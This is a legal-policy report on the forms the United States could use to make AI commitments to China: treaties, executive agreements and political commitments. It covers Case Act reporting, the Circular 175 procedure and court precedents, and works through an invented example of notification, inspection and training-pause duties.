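# Legal forms for US commitments on AI: political commitments, executive agreements and Senate treaties

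## Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments in US law

A US president who wants to promise China something about AI can use a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate; an executive agreement, which binds the country without that vote; or a political commitment, which creates no duty under international law. The choice determines who in Washington has to agree. It also largely determines how much China can rely on the promise later, and how much the promise helps anyone who wants a US company to comply.

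The United States and China have recently made promises about AI that, as reported, look like political commitments. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Researchers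 have proposed much heavier duties, including inspections and limits on training, and anyone who wants those has to decide which legal form to ask for.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

The word "treaty" has a broader meaning in international law than in US constitutional law. In international law, it means any binding agreement between states, whatever its title. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, uses the word in this sense. In US constitutional law, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Lawyers call this an Article II treaty, after the part of the Constitution that provides for it.

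Both houses of Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by ordinary legislation, so it was a treaty under international law but not under the US Constitution. To avoid this ambiguity in the word "treaty", US lawyers call any binding agreement an "international agreement", according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress.

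### The forms

For an Article II treaty, the executive branch negotiates and signs the text, the Senate consents and the president ratifies. The United States has traditionally used this form for all or many of its agreements on mutual defence, extradition, human rights and arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons are Article II treaties.

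An executive agreement is as binding internationally as a treaty, but the United States can join it without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The Constitution does not discuss executive agreements, but presidents have used them almost from the start. In 1792, for example, Congress authorized the Postmaster General to make arrangements with foreign postmasters about the mail. Lawyers classify executive agreements by the source of the president's authority.

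- An **executive agreement under a treaty** rests on authority in an earlier Article II treaty. An agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over US troops there rested on the two countries' security treaty.
- A **congressional-executive agreement** rests on an ordinary act of Congress, which can come before the negotiation or after it. NAFTA is the famous case of approval afterwards. The CLOUD Act of 2018 works the other way round: it authorized data-sharing agreements with certain foreign countries in advance.
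- A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was one. Among recent agreements for which the State Department has cited only those powers, the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine.

The categories are harder to separate in practice. A 2026 draft of the American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, published in The ALI Adviser, warns that some agreements have several sources of authority and that reasonable observers will classify them differently.

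A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding under international law. Officials also call these promises "non-binding instruments", and academics call them "soft law". They can still matter a great deal. The Helsinki Accords, which 35 countries signed in 1975, were political commitments on borders and human rights. An example for AI is the multilateral Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department must report the more significant political commitments to Congress under the Case Act, a 1972 statute.

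### Bound abroad, enforceable at home

Each of these forms raises two questions that are easily confused: whether the promise binds the United States towards other states, and whether anyone can enforce it inside the United States, against an official or a company.

According to the draft in The ALI Adviser, Article II treaties and executive agreements have the same status in international law. Senate approval therefore does not give a foreign government a stronger legal claim. If the United States breaks a political commitment, the other side can complain, retaliate or stop trusting the United States, but it cannot allege a breach of international law.

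Whether a commitment has force in domestic law depends on the provision as much as on the form. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, so US courts can apply them without a further statute. Others bind the country but, as Mulligan explains, US courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. The United States can therefore owe China a duty that no US official has the legal power to carry out.

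| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Does it bind the country towards other states? | Can US courts enforce it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Where it is self-executing; otherwise only after implementing legislation |
| Executive agreement under a treaty | The president, within the limits of an earlier Article II treaty | Yes | Sometimes, depending on its terms and on the earlier treaty |
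| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress | Yes | So far as a statute gives it effect |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Uncertain; the Supreme Court has upheld settlements of claims |
| Political commitment | The president or other executive officials | No | No; existing law stays as it was |

The "yes" in the third column assumes that the agreement has entered into force, which can happen long after the ceremony with the pens.

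### From signature to entry into force

Signing an Article II treaty normally fixes the text and signals support, but does not yet bind the country. The president then sends the treaty to the Senate. If two-thirds of the senators present consent, the president may ratify it, often subject to conditions the Senate has attached. Ratification is the formal act that binds the country, and it is done by the president, although people often say that the Senate "ratified" a treaty.

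A treaty's duties become binding when it enters into force, usually after conditions set out in its text are met. Two countries normally have to exchange instruments of ratification, the signed documents in which each confirms that it accepts the treaty. When there are many parties, each deposits its instrument with an agreed depositary.

A treaty can stall at any stage of this process. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, although US courts and officials treat much of it as customary law. Mulligan describes a maritime boundary agreement with Cuba that went to the Senate in 1978. Decades later, the executive branch was still applying it provisionally through a series of two-year executive agreements.

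Executive agreements do not require the Senate's consent. Some become binding on signature if the text provides for that, while others become binding only after a later step, such as a notice that each side has completed its domestic procedures. A political commitment is not legally binding, so it never enters into force. The Case Act instead refers to the date on which such an instrument "becomes operative".

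### How rare Article II treaties have become

The United States once made most of its international agreements as Article II treaties, which go through the Senate. In the first fifty years under the Constitution it concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to a count cited in the draft in The ALI Adviser. For 1939 to 1989 the State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties were a little under 6 percent of the total. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) gives a similar figure of less than 7 percent since the Second World War era. The share varies with the period and the method of counting. One tally for 1980 to 2000 lists 375 Article II treaties and 2,744 other agreements, which puts treaties at 12 percent.

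Congress has a role in most executive agreements, so these numbers do not mean that presidents act alone nine times out of ten. According to a study that the same draft restatement cites, 88.3 percent of the agreements that the United States reached between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 percent rested solely on executive authority.

The counts also give a postal arrangement the same weight as a nuclear arms treaty, and they leave out political commitments. That omission is serious. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026) quotes the legal scholars Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who concluded that most of the consequential agreements of the three administrations they studied were non-binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is probably the best-known example of a non-binding agreement.

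### "Treaty" or "international agreement"?

In 2025, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* prompted writers on AI safety to argue over which of these words to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published the draft among the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The drafters said they were not well versed in international law.

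Critics of the word "treaty" thought it would keep people from seriously considering the proposal. National security specialists know that a treaty in the US sense needs the Senate's consent, and they may assume that someone who uses the word loosely is an amateur who doesn't know how hard that consent is to get. "International agreement" covers more legal routes and is easier to win political support for. It also fits the likely order of events, since a lesser agreement often comes before a treaty. Some of the critics added that saying "treaty" does little harm once speakers show they know the difference between a treaty and other international agreements.

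One reply from defenders of "treaty" was that the word is correct in international law. Another was that people hear "agreement" as something a country can back out of, whereas MIRI had in mind something like the major nuclear arms control treaties. MIRI wanted to name what it believed would be sufficient, because it thought the worse outcome was to ask for something weaker, get it and find that it did not work. A third reply was that "international agreement" might suggest that the president's signature is enough under US law, when AI companies would probably challenge in court any ban that rested on the president's authority alone.

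MIRI has used both "treaty" and "agreement" for its proposal. In November 2025 its governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). People close to the work called the new label mostly rhetorical, but the substance had also changed. The earlier draft created a new international agency under a fifteen-seat council, while the later one puts the United States and China in charge at first and relies on their own intelligence services to check compliance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the revised text calls it an "Agreement" in the title and "the treaty" in places further down.

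The critics seem right about how the word sounds in Washington, but only the reply about domestic law has practical consequences. "International agreement" covers both agreements that Congress has approved by statute and those that only the president has signed. A campaigner who uses the phrase is therefore asking for something binding without specifying who must approve it. "Congressional-executive agreement" is clumsier but would often be closer to what they want.

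### A worked example

The following commitment is invented. It goes well beyond the incident channel and the dialogue of September 2026.

> The United States and China agree that, when a developer's AI passes an agreed milestone in automating AI research, the government with authority over that developer will:
>
> 1. notify the other government within 72 hours;
> 2. admit inspectors to named data centres within 30 days; and
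> 3. pause training runs above an agreed compute limit until the two governments complete a joint review.

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and compute is the amount of calculation the run uses. "Holding" a run means pausing it or not starting it.

Scher and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a feedback loop may produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, which leaves little time to negotiate. Duties tied to this milestone and agreed beforehand would be ready when that period began, and would burden neither country much until then.

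Lawyers would call each of the three a conditional obligation, which is a duty the parties accept now but which applies only if a stated event occurs. The trigger is the event together with the finding that it has occurred.

The duties are familiar from the path that MIRI sketches towards its full agreement, in which the two countries first notify each other of major training runs and only later accept inspections and binding limits. The timing differs, however. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, so they would probably consider a trigger set at that milestone too late. A government that doubts the danger might accept the example because the late trigger lets it sign without slowing anything down today.

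The three duties also make different demands on domestic law. US officials can send a notice to Beijing themselves, provided that the developer has told them what happened. Inspection is harder because the data centre may well belong to a private company. Whichever form the promise takes, inspectors will need either the owner's permission or a rule of US law that lets them in. The third duty requires the government to stop a business from doing something that may be lawful.

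## Making a political commitment on AI and reporting it to Congress

A political commitment is the quickest of these forms to make because it needs no vote in Congress. The officials who write it must still word it so that it does not legally bind the United States by accident, and they must check whether it has to be reported to Congress.

### Wording a promise that does not bind

Whether a text is legally binding depends mainly on what the governments intended. The State Department applies this test under its regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). A text's title does not settle the question, since a "memorandum of understanding" may be binding. Unusual form, such as a missing clause on entry into force, can be evidence that the governments did not intend to be bound, but it is not conclusive.

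Drafters therefore show their intent through their choice of words. The State Department's guidance on non-binding documents advises against "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and recommends "should" and "intend to". The governments are "participants" instead of "parties", and the text "becomes operative" instead of entering into force. Careful drafters also add a sentence stating that the document creates no legal obligations.

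That sentence matters more when the promise is precise. Under the regulation, binding agreements normally need specific terms, and vague ones usually show that the governments did not want to be bound. The US–China example is full of exact numbers, which makes it look like a binding agreement. Its drafters could keep the numbers if they made the non-binding intent plain:

> When a developer's AI passes an agreed milestone in automating AI research, the participant with authority over that developer intends to:
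>
> 1. notify the other participant within 72 hours;
> 2. arrange for inspectors to visit named data centres within 30 days; and
> 3. seek a pause in training runs above an agreed compute limit until the participants complete a joint review.
>
> This memorandum becomes operative on signature. It creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

Leaving a text's status unclear causes trouble later. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. A month later, in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026), a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, still found it "a bit murky" whether the deal was non-binding. The department has since listed the memorandum among its non-binding instruments, according to the Congressional Research Service.

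### Who can approve it

The executive branch traces the power to make political commitments to Article II of the Constitution, which it reads as letting the president speak for the country abroad and choose the form of diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department had cited only this authority for every non-binding instrument whose legal basis it had published through July 2026. At least one federal appeals court has accepted that the power covers non-binding commitments to foreign companies, at least when they are consistent with the president's domestic powers.

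Agencies use this power every day without going to the president. An agency that wants a binding agreement must first get State Department clearance through the Circular 175 procedure. Neither the Case Act nor the regulation requires this clearance for a non-binding agreement, as explained in *International Commitments* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The regulation says only that agencies should consult the department early "as appropriate", partly so that its lawyers can check that the wording is non-binding.

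### What Congress must see

For its first fifty years the Case Act covered only binding agreements. Congress had no general right to see political commitments, although presidents were using them more and more. The legal scholars Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built two databases, one of joint statements and communiqués and one of more formal documents, that together hold more than 3,000 US non-binding agreements. In a report printed in the Congressional Record as *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that the executive branch had sometimes refused to hand over the final text of non-binding documents.

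Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. The Act now covers any "qualifying non-binding instrument". The definition, which is in the U.S. Code under *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, has two parts. The United States must have made the instrument with a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign entity. In addition, one of two things must be true:

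- the instrument "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy; or
- the chair or the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee has written to the secretary of state about it.

The ranking member is the senior member from the minority party, so the minority can bring an instrument within the Act by letter without the majority's help. In April 2025 the Senate committee's ranking member did this for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary of state then sent Congress the text. The letter does not have to name a particular document, according to the committee's report in the Congressional Record.

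Without such a letter, everything depends on the word "significant". The Code of Federal Regulations lists seven factors for officials to weigh. They consider whether, and how far, the instrument:

- is important to relations with another country, for example because it starts a significant new policy;
- affects the rights or responsibilities of US citizens, US nationals or people in the United States;
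- affects the laws of US states;
- affects the federal budget;
- requires changes to US law;
- presents a new commitment or risk for the entire nation; and
- is of interest to Congress or the public.

The Senate committee had suggested most of these factors and wanted officials to favour disclosure in close cases. The regulation contains no such presumption and calls for an "objective wholistic assessment" of the context. The officials who make that assessment often work for the bureau or agency that negotiated the deal. At the State Department, each bureau names an official of at least deputy assistant secretary rank to identify significant instruments, while other agencies apply the factors themselves.

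Once an instrument qualifies, several deadlines apply. The dates in the last column assume that the United States and China sign the example on 1 March 2027 and that it becomes operative that day.

| Deadline | What has to happen | Date for the example |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after conclusion | The agency sends the State Department the text and the legal authority for it | 16 March 2027 |
| End of the month after conclusion | The State Department sends both to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees | 30 April 2027 |
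| End of the month after it becomes operative | The State Department reports it again and describes any new law or regulation needed to carry it out | 30 April 2027 |
| 120 days after it becomes operative | The State Department publishes the text and the legal information on its website | 29 June 2027 |

None of these duties applies while the governments are still negotiating. Congress therefore learns of a political commitment after the president has made it, unless the administration chooses to consult Congress earlier.

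The Act does not define "operative", which could matter for a conditional promise. Suppose that, under its terms, the example became operative only when an AI passed the milestone. Congress would still receive the text soon after signature. But on a literal reading, the 120 days for publication would begin only at the milestone, so the public might first see the promise after the pause had started.

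### Promises that may never reach Congress

Some political commitments fall outside the reporting system, and several of the gaps are ones that an AI promise could easily fall into.

Under the regulation, officials will usually not send Congress a document that records the "general outcomes" of a summit or similar meeting between senior US officials and their foreign counterparts, if it is made public within 30 days. The same goes for non-binding documents from the regular work of bodies such as the United Nations and the G20. This is reasonable because Congress can read the published text, but a short public summary can satisfy people who would have asked harder questions about a formal memorandum. Committee leaders can still bring such a document within the Act by writing to the secretary.

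The Act's reporting requirement does not cover any non-binding instrument that the government signs or carries out under authorities relied on by the Department of Defense, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The Senate committee said that the executive branch pressed for this exclusion and that the amendment could not have passed without it. The committee encouraged the armed services and intelligence committees to monitor these instruments instead.

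GAO's *International Agreements* (August 2026) reports that the Air Force, Army and Navy made 303 arrangements on buying and developing equipment in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, with a combined value of $64 billion. That total includes both binding agreements and non-binding instruments, so it does not show how much goes unreported to Congress. The Case Act does not require the department to share most of the non-binding ones externally, but Congress does require it to hand over non-binding documents made under AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom. Review by the department's senior offices typically takes between 3 and 15 months, so this route is not always fast.

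The Act requires officials to put the substance of an oral international agreement into writing, but it has no matching rule for oral political commitments. The Congressional Research Service thinks the definition could arguably cover them, but also cites Supreme Court case law suggesting the opposite reading, that Congress left the rule out on purpose. State Department officials told GAO that US agencies do not make oral international agreements at all, and the department reported none between October 2023 and March 2025.

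Under the regulation, whenever a question arises about whether an oral arrangement is a binding agreement, officials must write it down so that the State Department's lawyers can decide. Someone who wants to see the terms of a spoken deal on AI might therefore do better to question whether it is binding than to accept that it is not.

### How well the reporting works

GAO published the first audit of the amended Act in June 2026. It compared reporting dates with deadlines for all 311 unclassified agreements and instruments covered by the new rules that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. According to Hollis, 88 of these were non-binding. The department reported 90 of the 311 late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles.

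To check publication, the auditors drew a sample of 156 and searched the department's website for them in July 2025. They estimated that the department had published 86 percent of what it had to publish, but only 53 percent on time. Political commitments did better than binding agreements:

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% |
| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 77% | 100% |
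| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38% | 78% |

These figures exclude commitments that agencies never reported, because GAO examined only what agencies had submitted. The State Department sends agencies a monthly request, but they reply only if they have something to report. GAO recommended that the department periodically ask agencies to confirm that their submissions were complete. The department refused, calling this unreasonable.

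GAO also found that the department was not collecting all the information that Congress is supposed to get. On its form, the department did not ask agencies for the legal basis of a non-binding instrument or whether carrying it out would take a new law. Instead, it sent Congress the same standard statements for every instrument, including one that it expected no new legal authority to be necessary. That may well have been true of most of the 88, but it would be hard to defend for a promise to halt training runs.

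In March 2026 Lawfare, the online national security law publication that ran Hollis's article, sued the State Department and Secretary of State Marco Rubio over missing texts. These include deportation deals with Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, according to CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare. On 31 August the court rejected most of the department's arguments for dismissing the case. It held that Lawfare could sue because it had been unable to get information that the Act entitles the public to have. The court has not yet decided whether the department broke the law.

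If Lawfare wins, outsiders will have a way to force the government to publish an AI commitment that the Act covers. They still could not use a reporting failure to undo the commitment, because under the regulation such failures do not affect the status of a non-binding instrument.

### What the United States has promised on AI

The most detailed US political commitment on AI concerns its use by armed forces. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The text is public and describes what states "should" do. For example, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state decides for itself what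 counts as appropriate oversight, and there is no provision for inspections. The revised version dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has also reported a qualifying non-binding instrument with almost the same title, a multilateral "Political Understanding". Under the Act, Congress should therefore have the text. The defence exclusion depends on whose legal authority the government uses, so a document about the military can still go to Congress. For this one, the department cited the president's power to conduct diplomacy.

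The US position has changed from one international AI summit to the next. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognized that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, but China did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. In February 2026, both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration but stayed out of a separate declaration on military AI at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain. The texts are all public, and none specifies what a government must do about a particular AI system or by when, so the United States could join or refuse without changing anything at home.

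The United States and China have made fewer commitments directly to each other and put less of them in writing. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, and the two accounts largely match, but the leaders signed no joint document. They also did not define "human control", so it is unclear whether a system would comply if AI detected an attack and recommended a response, and an officer had two minutes to approve it.

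In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. There had been no earlier US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments again issued separate documents about the visit: a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and a list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Lawyers would not choose the words "fact sheet" or "understandings" for a treaty.

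The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, CBS News reported. But Xi used the visit to urge safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Because the governments published their accounts within days, US officials could probably treat the September outcome as an ordinary summit result and not send it to Congress. A later document setting out how the channel works would be harder to treat that way, especially if it listed the incidents a government should disclose.

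Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Neither government appears to have announced what came of it. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions did emerge that month, and the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit.

AsiaOne quoted Bessent describing the arrangement in different ways. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but at another he spoke only of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The broad version would require a human to take part when software chooses which drone to shoot down, while under the narrow one it would be enough for a human to order the campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in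 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives yet another account of the summit, in which the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its account deserves less weight than Bessent's own words. A published text would settle the matter, but neither government appears to have released one. The two governments can produce joint texts when they want to. On the day Trump and Xi met, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

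Congress may never receive the November understanding under the Case Act. If it is only oral, officials can argue that the Act does not require them to write it down. If they carry it out under the Pentagon's authorities, the defence exclusion applies, and a letter from a committee chair would not change that. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could put something in writing then.

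### The worked example as a political commitment

The US–China example would be a much more serious document than any of these. It would matter to relations with China, affect US companies and probably require changes to US law, so it would meet most of the seven factors. It would also go well beyond the "general outcomes" of a meeting. US officials would find it hard to justify keeping it from Congress unless they handled the whole arrangement through defence or intelligence authorities.

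Being non-binding would weaken the notification commitment least. US officials could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that an AI has passed the milestone. But a political commitment gives them no power to make the developer report this to them, so they would depend on existing law or the company's goodwill.

The government could only ask the owner of a data centre to let Chinese inspectors in. If the owner refused, Beijing could refuse American inspectors in return. The negotiators could reduce this risk by listing only data centres whose owners had already consented in writing. That would make the promise more credible, but the list would leave out any company that was hiding something.

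A political commitment is not enough to secure the pause. Officials could ask a developer to stop training, but a company that expected its competitors to continue would have a strong reason to refuse. Changing the wording would not solve this. If the government states that it intends to "seek" a pause, the United States can keep its promise even if no training run stops, and if it states that it intends to impose one, the president may lack the power to do so.

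The Case Act would at least bring this problem into the open, because the State Department would have to tell Congress what new legal authority the United States needed to carry out the commitment fully. A compulsory pause would probably require a statute. The president could promise Beijing that he would ask Congress for one, but Congress said in the 2022 amendment that the executive branch should not commit to specific legislative text in a non-binding instrument without congressional authorization. That provision is only advisory, but the president would need votes in Congress to pass the statute.

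## Binding the country on the president's authority alone

A president who wants to give China more than a political commitment can make a sole executive agreement, which binds the United States without Congress's approval. But he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, which give him far more control over diplomacy than over American companies.

### Clearing the agreement

Before anyone signs, officials must take the agreement through the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the State Department's manual for diplomats, sets out the rules.

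To start the procedure, the office that wants the agreement sends a request, called an "action memorandum," to the secretary of state or an official who holds the secretary's authority. Before sending it, the office must clear it with the State Department's lawyers, the department's congressional liaison bureau and any other agency with a substantial interest. For the US–China example, those agencies would surely include Defense and Commerce. The Commerce Department has its own order applying Circular 175 to agreements it negotiates, with a review by its general counsel.

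The memorandum must disclose any cost that the approved budget does not cover, and whether the United States would need a "significant regulatory action", roughly a major federal rule, to keep the promise. If it would need one, the department will not authorize the commitment until it has confirmation that officials consulted the White House budget office. A rule making developers stop training runs would almost certainly count, so the first document written would have to disclose this problem with the pause.

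A legal memorandum from the Office of the Legal Adviser accompanies the request and explains the authority for the type of agreement the office recommends. For a sole executive agreement, the lawyers can draw on the president's authority to represent the nation abroad, recognize foreign governments, command the armed forces and see that the laws are faithfully executed. They must also check that the agreement does not conflict with legislation Congress has passed within its powers.

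Officials are also supposed to consult Congress, although the manual gives them a lot of discretion. When they intend to negotiate a significant agreement, they should tell the appropriate congressional leaders and committees and keep them informed, including about whether the agreement needs new legislation. If the department's lawyers cannot settle whether it should be a treaty, the secretary decides. Officials consult Congress on that question "as may be appropriate", and nobody in Congress has a veto at this stage.

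Officials need written authority to negotiate. For a significant agreement, they need it before holding even exploratory talks with the other government. This authority does not include approval of any text, and negotiators must clear substantive changes before agreeing to them.

Officials need permission to sign an agreement as well as permission to negotiate it, though an office can request both in one memorandum. The lawyers must approve the final text, and a language officer must certify that the English and Chinese versions mean the same thing. Officials should not announce that the talks have succeeded until they have permission to sign. The two governments can then sign a single document in duplicate or exchange diplomatic notes, according to the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025).

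These are internal rules for officials, so they would probably not stop a president from settling the terms with Xi in person. The lawyers would then have to find authority for a deal the president had already made.

### Eight factors for choosing the form

The manual lists eight factors for choosing between an Article II treaty and an executive agreement but does not weight them. The second column applies the factors to the example.

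| Factor | The US–China example |
|---|---|
| How far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation | Very far: it could halt work in a leading industry and affect national security |
| Whether the parties intend it to affect state laws | Possibly: state trespass law would normally let an owner turn inspectors away |
| Whether it can take effect without new legislation | Notification probably can; compulsory inspections and the pause probably cannot |
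| Past US practice | Major arms control agreements have usually been treaties, but both houses approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms |
| What Congress prefers | For significant limits on armaments, the Senate has said that it will consider only treaties |
| How formal the agreement should be | Very formal, given the exact deadlines and the lack of trust between the two countries |
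| How long it will last and how quickly the country needs it | The duties are open-ended, which favours a treaty, but the milestone could arrive before the Senate votes |
| General international practice | Governments usually put arms inspections in formal, binding agreements |

Of these factors, only the need for speed clearly favours an executive agreement. A congressional-executive agreement would meet many of the other concerns about as well as a treaty, because both houses would have voted for it. The factors therefore make a stronger case for involving Congress than for involving the Senate in particular.

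### Cases about money

The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements mainly in disputes about claims and assets. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government, which assigned to the United States its claims to certain Russian assets in the US. One was a deposit that a Russian company had left with a New York bank before the Soviet government dissolved the company. The US government sued for the money. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Court held that the president could make this arrangement without the Senate's consent. It also held that the United States had a better claim to the deposit than the bank did, regardless of New York's policy on confiscated property.

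Five years later, *United States v. Pink* concerned a Russian insurer's remaining assets, which New York's insurance regulator held. The Supreme Court ruled that the president's power to recognize a foreign government included the power to remove obstacles to recognition, such as unsettled claims, and that state law had to yield.

The Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. To carry it out, the president cancelled creditors' legal holds on Iranian assets in the United States, ordered the transfer of those assets to Iran and suspended claims that could go to a new international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm with a claim against Iran, objected. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute, authorized the transfers. It found no statute that authorized the suspension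 of claims, but upheld it because presidents had long settled such claims by executive agreement and Congress had accepted the practice. Mulligan notes that in 2008 the Court suggested this reasoning might apply only to a narrow set of cases with a particularly long-standing practice.

These cases give little support to a president who wants to regulate AI. Presidents have settled foreign claims by executive agreement since 1799, but they have no comparable record of using such agreements to limit what American companies may build. A claims settlement also resolves an existing dispute, usually over a foreign government's debts or property. The pause would limit what a US company could do with its own computers, even if it had no dealings with China.

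Some scholars, including Clark (2007) in *Domesticating Sole Executive Agreements*, think the Court has already gone too far by giving the force of federal law to agreements that neither the Senate nor Congress had approved.

### The steel mills and the three categories

A better precedent for the pause is a case that the president lost. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to stop a strike from interrupting production. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do this without Congress. The case did not involve an international agreement, but courts still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion:

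- When Congress has authorized what the president does, his power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the answer is uncertain, and a long history of congressional acceptance helps the president. The suspended claims in *Dames & Moore* were upheld on this kind of reasoning.
- When Congress has opposed it, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can then act only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter, as it does for recognizing foreign governments.

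Sending a notice to Beijing would probably be lawful even if Congress had not addressed it, because communicating with foreign governments is a core part of the president's role. The legality of a compulsory pause without a statute would be uncertain at best. It would closely resemble the steel seizure, in which the president also gave orders to a private industry because he considered the situation too urgent to wait for Congress.

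Part of the pause might conflict with a statute. A provision that Mulligan traces to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 generally bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or further legislation. If the compute limit covered the Pentagon's training runs, opponents could argue that Congress had already barred the president from making that commitment alone.

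Presidents have made major agreements on their own. Justia's *Executive Agreements on the Sole Constitutional Authority of the President* describes how James Monroe agreed with Britain in 1817 to limit armaments on the Great Lakes. Nearly a year later he asked the Senate whether he had needed its consent, and it approved the agreement by a two-thirds vote. In 1940 Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on naval bases. Attorney General Jackson relied heavily on the president's inherent powers to defend the deal, but he also cited statutes that he thought authorized it. These examples are of limited help with AI because Monroe and Roosevelt were making decisions about the government's own ships.

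### How the executive branch reads the power

The State Department now uses the president's constitutional authority for many kinds of agreements besides claims settlements. In its September 2026 review, the Congressional Research Service listed agreements for which the department had cited no statute or treaty. For some, including agreements on the legal status of US forces in Ecuador and Paraguay, the department cited the president's powers as commander in chief and in conducting foreign relations. For others it cited only the "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that does not appear in the Constitution. This second group includes the agreement establishing the Board of Peace, an international body that Trump chairs, as well as a US–Ukraine reconstruction investment fund and economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries. The department did not explain how the power covered each of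 them.

The economic agreements stretch the power a long way. Many people have questioned whether a president can make trade agreements on his own authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*. Security agreements have caused similar arguments. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) argued that George W. Bush had exceeded his authority by concluding one with Iraq without Congress.

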